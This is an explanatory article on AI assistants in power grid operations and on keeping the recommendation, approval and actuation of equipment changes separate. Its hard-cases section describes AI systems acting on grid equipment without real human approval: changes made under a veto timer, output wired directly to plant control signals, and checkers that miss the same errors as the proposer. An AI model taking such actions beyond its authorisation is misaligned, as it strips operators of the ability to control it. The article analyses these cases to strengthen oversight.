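# Separating recommendation, approval and actuation in AI-assisted power grid operations

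## How grid equipment is controlled and where AI is used

In AI-assisted grid operation, artificial intelligence (AI) software suggests changes to a running power grid, such as opening a switch or lowering a power plant's output, and another party decides whether to make them. A power grid is the network of generators, high-voltage lines, transformers and switches that carries electricity from power plants to customers. People in control rooms run it around the clock, using computers that collect measurements from the network and send commands back. Control rooms have used AI mainly for forecasting. Grid operators, laboratories and software companies are now also building assistants on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. These assistants can read alarms and procedures and propose what to do next.

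### Balance, limits and the single-loss rule

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so the power that generators and batteries feed in must at every moment match what customers draw plus what the network loses as heat. Most large generators are heavy spinning machines. When demand exceeds supply, they give up some of their rotational energy and slow down. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe). Falling frequency therefore means there is too little generation somewhere on the connected network, and rising frequency means there is too much.

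How fast frequency falls depends on how much spinning mass is connected. Just after a power plant drops out, the rate of change is

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the lost power, $S$ is the combined capacity of the machines still running, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which their rotation alone could supply their full output. Suppose a 60-hertz grid has 50,000 megawatts of spinning machines with an $H$ of 4 seconds, and it loses a 1,000-megawatt plant. Frequency starts to drop by 0.15 hertz per second. With no response it would pass 59.5 hertz, roughly where automatic relays in much of North America begin to disconnect customers, in a little over three seconds. No human operator works at that speed. Governors, the speed controllers on generators, raise output within seconds, and a central program then sends plants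 adjusted targets every few seconds until frequency recovers. This automation is decades older than the AI tools now arriving in control rooms.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, differs from one substation to the next, while frequency is nearly the same across a whole connected grid. Operators keep voltage within a band, often about 5 percent either side of the intended value on high-voltage lines. Excess voltage damages insulation. If voltage drops too low, it can keep falling, because many motors then draw more current, which lowers it further. Operators correct voltage by switching equipment such as capacitor banks, adjusting transformers, and asking generators to change their voltage settings.

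A line rating is the most power or current that a line may carry. Current heats the metal, which expands and makes the line sag towards trees and the ground. Enough heat permanently weakens the metal. Because heating takes time, owners usually give a line a normal rating for continuous use and a higher emergency rating for limited periods. Ratings also change with conditions. Temporarily lowering a line's capacity is called derating, and according to the trade outlet GovTech, it typically happens in California during high winds and hot weather.

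Power spreads over every available path according to the electrical properties of each, so an operator can't send it down a chosen line. When one line drops out, its share moves to the others almost at once. For example, two identical parallel lines, each rated at 500 megawatts and carrying 300, are within their limits. If one drops out, the other carries 600. If that line then fails too, its load moves to lines further away, and a local fault can grow into a regional blackout.

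Operators guard against this with the single-loss rule, which engineers call the N-1 criterion. They run the grid so that losing any one line, transformer or generator would leave everything else within its limits. The rule costs money because it leaves capacity idle and sometimes requires an expensive plant to run in place of a cheap one. It also means that operators often act on something that hasn't happened. In the two-line example, no meter shows an overload. The case for cutting the flow rests on a calculation, and anyone asked to approve the cut is judging that calculation.

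### Inside the control room

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, divides the control room's work into three steps: knowing how much load there will be, scheduling generation to meet it, and identifying which lines will carry the power. Operators do this mainly with two systems. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) collects measurements and the position of each breaker (a switch that can interrupt heavy current) from substations and power plants every few seconds, and sends commands back to them. The energy management system is the software that processes those measurements.

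Its first job is to establish what the grid is actually doing. Meters drift, messages arrive late, and some sites report nothing. State estimation turns this imperfect material into one consistent picture. The unknown is the state $x$: the size and timing of the voltage at every connection point, from which all the flows follow. The software chooses the $x$ that minimises

$$J(x) = \sum_i \frac{\big(z_i - h_i(x)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

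where $z_i$ is a measurement, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter ought to read if $x$ were true, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's usual error, so that better meters count for more.

Suppose meters at a junction report 100 megawatts flowing in, and 60 and 45 flowing out. These readings can't all be right, because inflow must equal outflow. If the three meters are equally accurate, the best fit is about 101.7 megawatts in, with 58.3 and 43.3 out. A reading far from its fitted value is suspect, and the software can discard it and recalculate the fit. This method works much less well when several false readings agree with one another, because they can then lie close to their fitted values.

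Contingency analysis applies the single-loss rule to the estimated state. The software removes one element at a time from a model of the grid and lists each loss that would push something past its limit. It often runs hundreds or thousands of cases every few minutes. Engineers at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, use the real-time version during fires and extreme weather to look for dangerous losses across the western grid, according to CAISO's *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability*.

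The person reading these results often cannot control the equipment directly. An independent system operator such as CAISO balances supply and demand over a wide area and monitors the whole network, but other companies own the lines, and a transmission company's own control room usually operates the breakers. A plant operator raises or lowers a generator's output on instruction. A neighbouring operator runs the adjoining grid, and because power crosses the boundary on shared lines, a change on one side shifts flows on the other. Field crews operate switches that have no remote control, carry out repairs, and may be the only people who know that someone is standing beside a line that the screen shows as dead.

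"System operator" can mean either the organisation or the person at the desk. In North America, the person at the desk must pass an exam set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, and then trains on the particular network. Choi and colleagues say that operators consult one another and reach consensus on decisions. They count 1,926 pages in the NERC standards, excluding regional rules and each company's own procedures. They propose using a language model to find the right page during an emergency, among other tasks.

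### What AI does in control rooms at the end of 2026

The largest US grid operators describe AI as a help to their staff. PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., held a meeting on the subject in October 2026. Its chief strategy officer wrote afterwards, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026). The column, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, lists outage planning, forecasting and operator training among the things AI tools can do for PJM and its members. The only tool Khan names as already in use is HyperQ, built with Google's Tapestry project. It reviews paperwork from developers who want to connect new power plants, checking, for instance, whether an applicant has proved control of the site. This work is separate from the real-time control of the grid.

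The clearest use of AI in grid operations is forecasting. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 percent of the state's load, described two of its forecasting tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold. The other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can vary their use. Both update hourly and forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven machine-learning models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. A bad forecast can lead an operator to schedule the wrong plants, so these tools affect reliability, but they only output numbers and don't propose actions.

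In August 2025, ERCOT was still developing a second kind of tool, to find faulty prices in its real-time market. Most such errors come from bad input data, and the existing rule-based checks could miss some of them for more than six months. The same paper mentions, only as a potential use, language models that would suggest adjustments to operators or recommend emergency measures such as cutting off some customers.

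Electric utilities, the companies that own lines and serve customers, use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden (2026) in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. Wilden reports that inconsistent output and output that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could trace, after the fact, which inputs an AI system had used and why it acted as it did.

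Language-model work is further along in outage planning than in other areas, though exactly how far is unclear. An "outage" here means a line or generator is out of service, usually for maintenance, not that customers have lost power. CAISO receives hundreds of requests a day to take equipment out of service. Staff read each one, look up past cases and procedures, and calculate how the loss would affect the grid. To speed this up, CAISO has been trying out Genie, an assistant from the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, operators in July 2025 were testing four component programs separately, including one that picks out key terms in a request and flags discrepancies, and another that searches for similar past outages.

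In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO officials Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote that the prototype would also recommend next steps, but that its suggestions would stay advisory and operators would keep the final decision. CAISO still called the project a pilot in its review of 2025. However, *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an article by OATI senior vice-president Khuhro, describes the system as live in production at CAISO and able to analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. This is a vendor's account of its own product, although it draws on a 2026 conference talk by Gopinathan. The article describes Genie preparing and monitoring outage reviews for human reviewers, and does not describe it operating equipment.

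Alarm assistants are at an earlier stage. A serious disturbance can set off alarms faster than anyone can read them, and a language model can group them and explain them in ordinary sentences. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), which does research for the utility industry, has put a tool called aLLarMa online for anyone to test. A user types a question and gets back a table, a diagram and an explanation. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says that this design eliminates hallucinations, the false statements that such models sometimes produce, but it gives no error rate to support the claim. This year's version adds a small feature, "basic suggested actions", so the tool now proposes changes to the grid as well as explaining it.

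The most ambitious design is eGridGPT, from Choi and colleagues' laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). It combines a language model with a network twin, a computer model of the grid used to predict the effects of an action before anyone takes it. In the 2024 design, the assistant reads the relevant procedures, suggests actions, simulates them on the twin and recommends the best one. A human operator then decides, because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

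Choi and colleagues reported a test that was much narrower than the design. Control rooms and planning departments often use different names for the same equipment, and the researchers had a language model match the two sets of names. They then simulated a grid event on the converted grid model, and the power flow and frequency were close to those from the control room's version. The matching worked and would save engineers tedious labour, but the test did not assess the quality of the assistant's advice during an emergency.

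A later presentation, NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), lists two intended uses, which are handling floods of 1,000 alarms an hour and running outage studies that cover 1,000 scenarios in half an hour. By June 2026 the project had an alarm dashboard running on a local AI model. Choi (2026) presented the dashboard in *Control Room of the Future* and also described several obstacles. Confidentiality agreements restrict access to the data that a model would need for training, and extreme events may not resemble anything in that data. A language model also produces probable answers, which may not obey the physical laws that govern the grid.

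The Genesis Mission, a US government programme of AI for science, made its first selections in July 2026. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported that it funds tools for managing grid operations, speeding up connection studies and supporting operators in real time. Most of the portfolio is in other fields. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) describes projects across energy, basic science and national security, and the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297. One grid award went to a team led by Arizona State University for a scenario-planning tool meant to help speed up infrastructure planning, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026).

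Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) state in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper, that grid operators already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault means opening breakers, which would put AI in direct control of equipment. They cite only an article on the website of Plexigrid, a grid software company, which is weak support for such a strong claim. The white paper is more useful on the rules. Stewart and colleagues find no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expect standards to lag behind adoption. They say utilities may need designs with a manual fallback for high-consequence uses such as autonomous protection.

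An AI-assisted change to grid equipment has three stages. In recommendation, the assistant proposes an action. In approval, a party with authority to refuse the action decides that it may go ahead. In actuation, the physical change happens, such as a breaker opening or a generator's output changing.

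## What counts as a recommendation, an approval and an actuation

Suppose two parallel lines carry power between the same two substations. Each is rated to carry 500 megawatts continuously or 600 megawatts for 15 minutes. One line trips (its protective relays open its breakers), and the other now carries 580 megawatts. The control room has 15 minutes to reduce the flow to 500 megawatts or less.

An AI assistant proposes moving 100 megawatts of generation. A plant on the sending side would lower its output by 100 megawatts and one on the receiving side would raise its output by as much, so that supply still matches demand. The flow on the line would fall by only 90, because the other 10 were reaching customers by different routes:

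$$F_{\text{new}} = F_{\text{old}} - s\,\Delta P = 580 - 0.9 \times 100 = 490 \text{ megawatts}$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the amount of generation moved and $s$ is the share of it that shows up as a change in flow on this line. The assistant gets $s$ from a model of the network, and the answer leaves little margin for error. If $s were 0.75, the same move would leave 505 megawatts on the line, which is still too much.

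The assistant also offers the alternative of opening breaker K. This would take another piece of equipment out of service and push power onto routes that avoid the overloaded line. It would work almost at once, whereas power plants need minutes to change their output. But it would leave the grid with one fewer path just after it had lost a line.

### Recommendation

A recommendation is a proposed action that changes nothing on the grid until a person or another system accepts it. In this case, the assistant gives the names of two plants, an amount, a deadline and a predicted flow.

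If the assistant's output goes straight to the power plants, it is a command, even if it is labelled a recommendation. An output such as "reduce loading on the line" is not a recommendation either, because it contains no specific action that anyone could accept. The operator would have to choose which plants to adjust and by how many megawatts, and would therefore be the one proposing the action.

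Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, built a language model whose recommendations are specific enough for software to check. They studied public safety power shutoffs, in which a utility turns off lines in dangerous weather to keep them from starting wildfires. This may overload other lines and force the operator to cut off customers. Turning off a few more lines can help by steering power away from a bottleneck.

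Finding the best lines to open is a slow optimisation problem. The aim is to minimise

$$\sum_g c_g P_g + \gamma \sum_i P_i^{s}$$

where $P_g$ is the output of generator $g$, $c_g$ is its cost per megawatt, $P_i^{s}$ is the demand cut off at location $i$, and $\gamma$ is the penalty for each megawatt cut. The operator may open at most three extra lines. Chehade and Zhu created 200 simulated shutoffs and had an optimiser solve them in advance, using a simplified model that ignores voltage. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to imitate the optimiser's answers on some of these shutoffs and kept the rest for testing. Then they trained it further on 440 pairs of plans, where the preferred plan in each pair kept voltages closer to normal.

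The model replies in a fixed format. For example, "open(S6:135)" means opening line 135 in corridor S6, and "do_nothing" means leaving the grid alone. Software then checks that the format is valid, every listed line is still in service, and the plan stays within the limit of three. It can also draw several plans from the model, run each through a power-flow calculation and keep the best. If no plan passes, the system uses a safe default such as doing nothing.

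The test grid had 118 connection points and 186 lines. With the untuned language model, the full power-flow calculation found no solution in half of the scenarios. Fine-tuning cut the failure rate to below 10%. A small conventional neural network failed even less often but sometimes chose much more expensive plans. In the scenarios where all the trained methods produced a workable grid, the language model with extra voltage training had the best median voltages, but every method had some bad cases.

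These results show that a plan can pass a format check, naming real lines and respecting the limit, and still describe a grid that may not be able to run. The fallback of doing nothing can also leave customers without power during a shutoff when a better plan would have kept them supplied. The input lists which lines are out and which may open but leaves out the network's numerical data, so the model can't have calculated the flows. It has learned which answers tend to go with which outage patterns, and it returns a list without reasons. Chehade and Zhu fairly describe it as a generator of candidate plans. Even a plan that passes every check is only a recommendation, because nobody with authority has agreed to open anything.

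### Approval

An approval covers one specified action. The party giving it needs authority, information, time and a real power to refuse.

Authority over the overloaded line may be split, with the system operator instructing the two plants and a transmission company operating breaker K. If the person at the system operator's desk clicks "accept" on the recommendation to open K, the breaker stays closed until the transmission company's operator opens it, and that operator may know of a reason not to, such as a crew working nearby.

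The operator approving the proposal needs to know the current flow, both ratings, the minutes left, the predicted 490 megawatts, the assumption behind the 0.9, and what will happen if they reject the proposal. If all of this comes from the assistant, the operator can judge only whether the proposal is internally consistent. The operator has less than 15 minutes to decide, because the plants need part of that time to change their output.

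The power to refuse is the easiest of the four to fake. A screen can have a "reject" button even though the operator has no other plan ready and no tool for making one. A company can also discourage refusals, for instance by counting them against its staff. In either case the operator can refuse in theory but will hardly ever do so.

An approval permits one action in one state of the grid. Approval to move 100 megawatts at a flow of 580 doesn't cover opening K. It also doesn't cover the same move ten minutes later if the flow has changed, so an approval should have an expiry time. If any of the four conditions is missing, the step doesn't count as approval. For example, an operator who gets three seconds and an "OK" button is logged as the approver without having checked anything.

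### Actuation

If the operator chooses to move generation, the plants make the physical change, and if the choice is to switch, the mechanism inside breaker K makes it. This stage changes the grid and produces new measurements of it.

A command sent from the control room can have no effect because the breaker sticks or the plant is already at its minimum output. A screen that shows "done" as soon as the command is sent would then be wrong. A command can also have only part of its intended effect. If the plants move 60 megawatts instead of 100, the flow drops to 526 and the line is still overloaded. The operator therefore has to check the line's meter to see whether the action worked.

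### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant announces that it will move the 100 megawatts in 60 seconds unless the operator vetoes it. The operator is on the phone to a field crew and doesn't see the announcement, so the change goes ahead. Nobody approved it, because nobody decided to make it. When an overloaded line needs relief within seconds, acting can be safer than waiting for a distracted operator. That argument is weak here because the system still has about 14 minutes to get an actual answer. A company that still wants the veto can use advance authorisation, which means approving a class of actions, under stated conditions, before the event that triggers them. The log should then record "no objection" rather than "approved".

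Approval is harder to judge for a batch of actions. An operator who signs a list of twelve switching steps has approved twelve actions if the list spells out each step and the operator could have struck out any of them. If the operator agrees to "whatever the assistant finds necessary this hour", the permission can only be an advance authorisation, because it specifies no action to approve. Some plans should be accepted or refused as a whole. For example, the optimiser that Chehade and Zhu used chooses up to three lines to open together, and opening two of the three might be worse than opening none.

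Volume also matters. If OATI's assistant analyses 500 outage requests in one run, a person would need more than four hours to spend 30 seconds on each result. If someone signs off all 500 in ten minutes, most of them have had no human check, though the signer may have looked closely at the few that the software flagged.

An AI that ranks the only options an operator sees has already made part of the decision. For the overloaded line, the screen shows the generation move and breaker K. The tripped line might be able to go back into service, or a neighbouring operator might be able to change its own flows, but neither option appears. Choosing between the two shown is a real approval only if the operator can reject both and still find another option in time. This requires tools that work without the assistant, such as the control room's ordinary contingency analysis. If one of the two options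 is obviously bad, the operator has even less choice.

Operators also edit proposals. Suppose the operator thinks 100 megawatts is more than necessary and changes it to 85. The flow would then fall by 76.5 megawatts, to 503.5, and the line would stay over its limit. The edited version is a new proposal, so the assistant's prediction of 490 doesn't apply to it, and someone needs to rerun the calculation before the command goes out. The operator is now both proposer and approver. Operators routinely work this way without AI, but the log shouldn't describe the edited proposal as an AI recommendation that a human approved.

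In the last case, nobody clicks anything. Many plants automatically follow the targets the central balancing program sends them. If a company connects the assistant's output to that signal, the assistant's "recommendation" moves turbines directly. By the definitions above, that output is a command. Any approval lies in the earlier decision to connect the two and in the limits someone set on the signal.

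Forecasts don't fit the three stages well. When a program uses predicted demand to set plant output, the operator has no proposed action to refuse, so the check has to apply to the forecast or to the limits within which the program may act on it.

### NERC's three modes and the passive/active split

A November 2024 NERC white paper describes three modes for AI in real-time operations. In active control, the AI itself makes changes to the grid. In co-pilot mode, the AI works alongside an operator, who makes the final decision. In decision support, the AI gives the operator information or options, and people do the rest.

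Decision support belongs to the recommendation stage, or comes before it if the tool only forecasts. Active control involves no approval of individual actions, so any approval must come in advance. Co-pilot mode is harder to classify. One co-pilot might draft a switching plan that the operator enters by hand in SCADA. Another might hold the command ready and send it when the operator clicks once. Both have a human approval stage, but clicking requires much less of the operator, and NERC warns that it can become a habit.

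*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) draws a simpler distinction between passive AI, which produces recommendations, and active AI, which directly influences control. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance comes from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies suggest that companies put passive AI's recommendations through their existing change-management process. They urge caution with active AI because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise companies to limit such control where no human is in the loop. Where AI is rewriting control logic, they want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to create points at which a person can step in.

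They say more bluntly that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means preventing physical harm to people or property, which would arguably include relieving an overloaded line. Under this advice, a language model could draft the proposal to move 100 megawatts, but someone else would have to decide on it.

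The one-click co-pilot is hard to place in this scheme. An operator makes the decision, as with a passive tool, but the software needs a connection through which it can send commands to equipment. An intruder who takes over the software also gains that connection. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI no standing access back in. A one-click co-pilot probably can't meet that preference, though a co-pilot whose plans an operator retypes can.

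The advice to use the existing change process fits the agencies' own example, a read-only system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. It fits the overloaded line less well, because a process built for planned changes is unlikely to finish within 15 minutes. The nearest equivalent there is the operator's normal procedure for issuing an instruction.

Other parts of the guidance apply easily to the grid. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and setting thresholds at which a system reverts to its non-AI method. They also recommend that logs record the AI under an identity separate from any human user's. This is important for accountability because if the assistant works under the operator's login, nobody can tell afterwards who proposed an action and who approved it.

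Both documents are advisory. A NERC white paper isn't a reliability standard, and the agencies state that following their guidance is voluntary. The agencies do insist that humans are responsible for physical safety, but they don't specify which humans.

### Who may approve, and who answers for the result

In most of North America, NERC's reliability standards are binding, and companies that break them can be fined. PER-003 requires the companies that run the high-voltage grid to staff their real-time desks with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable, either by acting directly or by giving operating instructions to others. The plant or company that receives an instruction must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. Operators have authority, granted in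 advance, to disconnect customers in an emergency.

NERC's glossary already distinguishes recommendations from commands. It defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel to change or preserve the state of some part of the grid, and it excludes discussions of options. By that definition, the assistant's two suggestions for the overloaded line are options, and one becomes an instruction when an operator issues it.

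The plant operator's limited right to refuse adds another, narrow check. Someone at the plant may know that a pump has failed and that the unit can't safely raise its output by 100 megawatts, but probably knows nothing about the overloaded line and so can't judge whether the move is a good idea.

If the action turns out badly, the company answers to the regulator. A vendor may owe the company money under their contract, but the company keeps its duties under the standards.

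These rules require a qualified person at the desk, but they don't require that person to approve every movement of equipment. They couldn't, because governors and protective relays act too fast for a person to approve each action. A company that let an AI adjust power plants while a certified operator watched would not obviously break the staffing rule, though it would still be responsible for the consequences.

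Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it didn't flag. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

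Together the two articles cover authority, information and the power to refuse. Neither sets a minimum time for a decision, although oversight that leaves no time to think could hardly be effective. Article 14 also requires a power to override, which is weaker than requiring consent in advance, so a system with the 60-second veto might comply with it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing what they require. For the category that includes electricity supply, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a system already in use by then stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

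Article 14 applies to a grid tool in this category only if the tool is a "safety component". The July regulation narrowed that term to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Tools used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or automation don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. According to McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's draft guidelines would also require the company using the tool to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

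The European Commission's draft examples draw a fine line between systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, the Commission reasons, because it only adds to the operator's options and a false warning creates no outage. This reasoning covers false alarms but not outages the system misses, which an operator who has come to rely on the warnings may not look for. McCann FitzGerald list as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. The overload assistant seems closer to that system, since it exists to deal with a dangerous flow, but its provider could still argue that it is an optimisation tool. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) wouldn't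 settle such a dispute, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under this approach, a tool that only recommends is more likely to fall outside the high-risk class, because a human makes the decision. But Article 14 then does not require the tool's provider to make sure that the human can decide well.

New York has started by requiring utilities to disclose how they use AI. On 17 September 2026, state regulators launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Utilities will have to report on their AI operations twice a year, and The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the measure as one of the first of its kind in the country. King (2026), in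 *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, gives facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as examples of current uses, none of which involves opening a breaker. The reporting requirement doesn't determine who may approve an AI's proposal, but it could show the regulator which tools are connected to the equipment, if utilities have to include that information.

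## Why the stages are kept separate

The argument for keeping recommendation, approval and actuation separate has four premises. Whoever proposes actions is sometimes wrong. A separate checker catches some errors that the proposer can't. Equipment moves only on approved commands. The delay does less harm than the prevented errors would have done. If the checker catches nothing, or commands can bypass it, the separation adds delay without any benefit. If the checker works but is too slow, the separation does more harm than good.

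### How many errors get through

Proposers make mistakes. In Chehade and Zhu's shutoff tests, even the fine-tuned model sometimes proposed a grid for which the power-flow calculation found no solution. People also misread screens and select the wrong breaker. The important questions are how often these errors happen and how many of them a checker stops.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of proposals are wrong and the checker misses 10% of those. Out of 1,000 proposals, 20 are wrong and 2 of them get through, or 0.2% of all proposals.

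This calculation treats the checker's mistakes as unrelated to the proposer's. Now suppose a fifth of the errors have a cause that also blinds the checker, such as a false meter reading that both rely on. The share of proposals that are wrong and still get through is then

$$0.02 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1) = 0.0056$$

or 0.56%. Four of the 20 wrong proposals pass automatically, and the checker misses 1.6 of the other 16. That is nearly three times as many errors as before, with the same proposer and an equally careful checker.

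The overloaded line could produce this kind of error. Suppose the true value of $s$ is 0.75, but the assistant's network model uses 0.9, so the proposed move would leave the line over its limit. An operator who reruns the calculation on the same model will get the same 490 megawatts and approve the move. Checking the arithmetic more carefully wouldn't prevent this shared-evidence failure.

Reliability engineers split the failures of redundant hardware this way and call the shared fraction beta. In the example, halving the checker's ordinary miss rate to 5% lowers the final figure from 0.56% to 0.48%, while halving the shared fraction lowers it to 0.38%. Even a checker that never missed an ordinary error would let 0.4% through. So a company would gain more here from giving the checker a different source of information than from having it check the same source more carefully.

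This assumes that no command is carried out without approval. If a tenth of commands bypass the checker, perhaps because operators use an emergency shortcut, the figure rises from 0.56% to about 0.70%. The increase could be larger, because people tend to use shortcuts when they are rushed, and rushed proposals are probably wrong more often.

### How much delay is worth accepting

Suppose a wrong action costs, on average, 200,000 dollars more than what the operator would do instead. With the shared causes included, the checker stops 72% of wrong proposals, so it saves 0.02 × 0.72 × 200,000 = 2,880 dollars per proposal.

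Checkers also reject good proposals. If this one rejects 3% of them, and each of those rejections costs 20,000 dollars because the operator has to use a more expensive plan, the average loss is 0.98 × 0.03 × 20,000 = 588 dollars. That leaves a benefit of 2,292 dollars. If each minute of waiting costs 500 dollars, the longest delay worth accepting is about 4.6 minutes. In general,

$$t_{\max} = \frac{e\,c\,L - (1-e)\,r\,R}{d}$$

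where $e$ is the share of proposals that are wrong, $c$ is the share of those that the checker stops, $L$ is the extra cost of a wrong action, $r$ is the share of good proposals that the checker rejects, $R$ is the cost of each such rejection, and $d$ is the cost of a minute's delay.

A much better proposer can reverse the result. If only 0.1% of proposals are wrong and the other numbers stay the same, checking saves 144 dollars per proposal but wrong rejections cost 599. The company would then lose money on the checker even if it answered instantly. But if a wrong action could black out a region and cost 50 million dollars, checking would save 36,000 dollars per proposal and easily be worth it. This is a reason to have stricter approval for material actions (those with serious enough consequences) and lighter approval for the rest.

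Treating each minute of delay as equally harmful is also a simplification. On the overloaded line, waiting does little harm at first, but the harm jumps once too little time remains for the plants to change their output, because the operator then loses that option.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known evidence on how large the shared fraction is likely to be comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system follows the majority of their outputs. Its claimed reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

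Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They gave all the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the 241 results from each run with those of a reference program. They counted any discrepancy as a failure.

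The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they had failed independently, the chance of two or more failing on the same input would have been

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the failure rate of program $i$. The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. Over a million inputs, this predicts about 127 coincident failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the subject. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

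About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, always when the first did too. Knight and Leveson blamed this fault on a poor grasp of geometry rather than on the specification.

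A checker could make the same mistake as the AI assistant that proposed the plan, even if different companies wrote the two programs. Each company might choose a simplified grid model that ignores voltage because it is the standard one. Both programs could then accept a plan that causes voltage collapse.

The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of the method, and his former students. They objected that the student programmers had followed no proper development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They also said that their own later experiment had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and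 had never tested independence. They explained that a voting system breaks down when programs fail together, which can happen even when their faults are different. They also noted that the long UCLA specification fixed much of the design, leaving the programmers less room to differ.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the narrow question of independence. A NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, it reached the same conclusion as they did, and one of their critics had taken part in it. The objection about size is harder to dismiss, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged in their original paper that their result might not extend to other programs.

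In their reply, they report an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, so voting still removed more than nine-tenths of the failures. They never concluded that redundancy was useless, but they objected to engineers calculating a system's reliability as if failures were independent and then trusting the answer where lives were at stake.

### The same test with AI programmers

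In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of these programs, 27 never failed in a million runs, but the rest produced 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake when testing whether three points fit inside a given circle. They calculated the circle passing through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

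Changing the supplier did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

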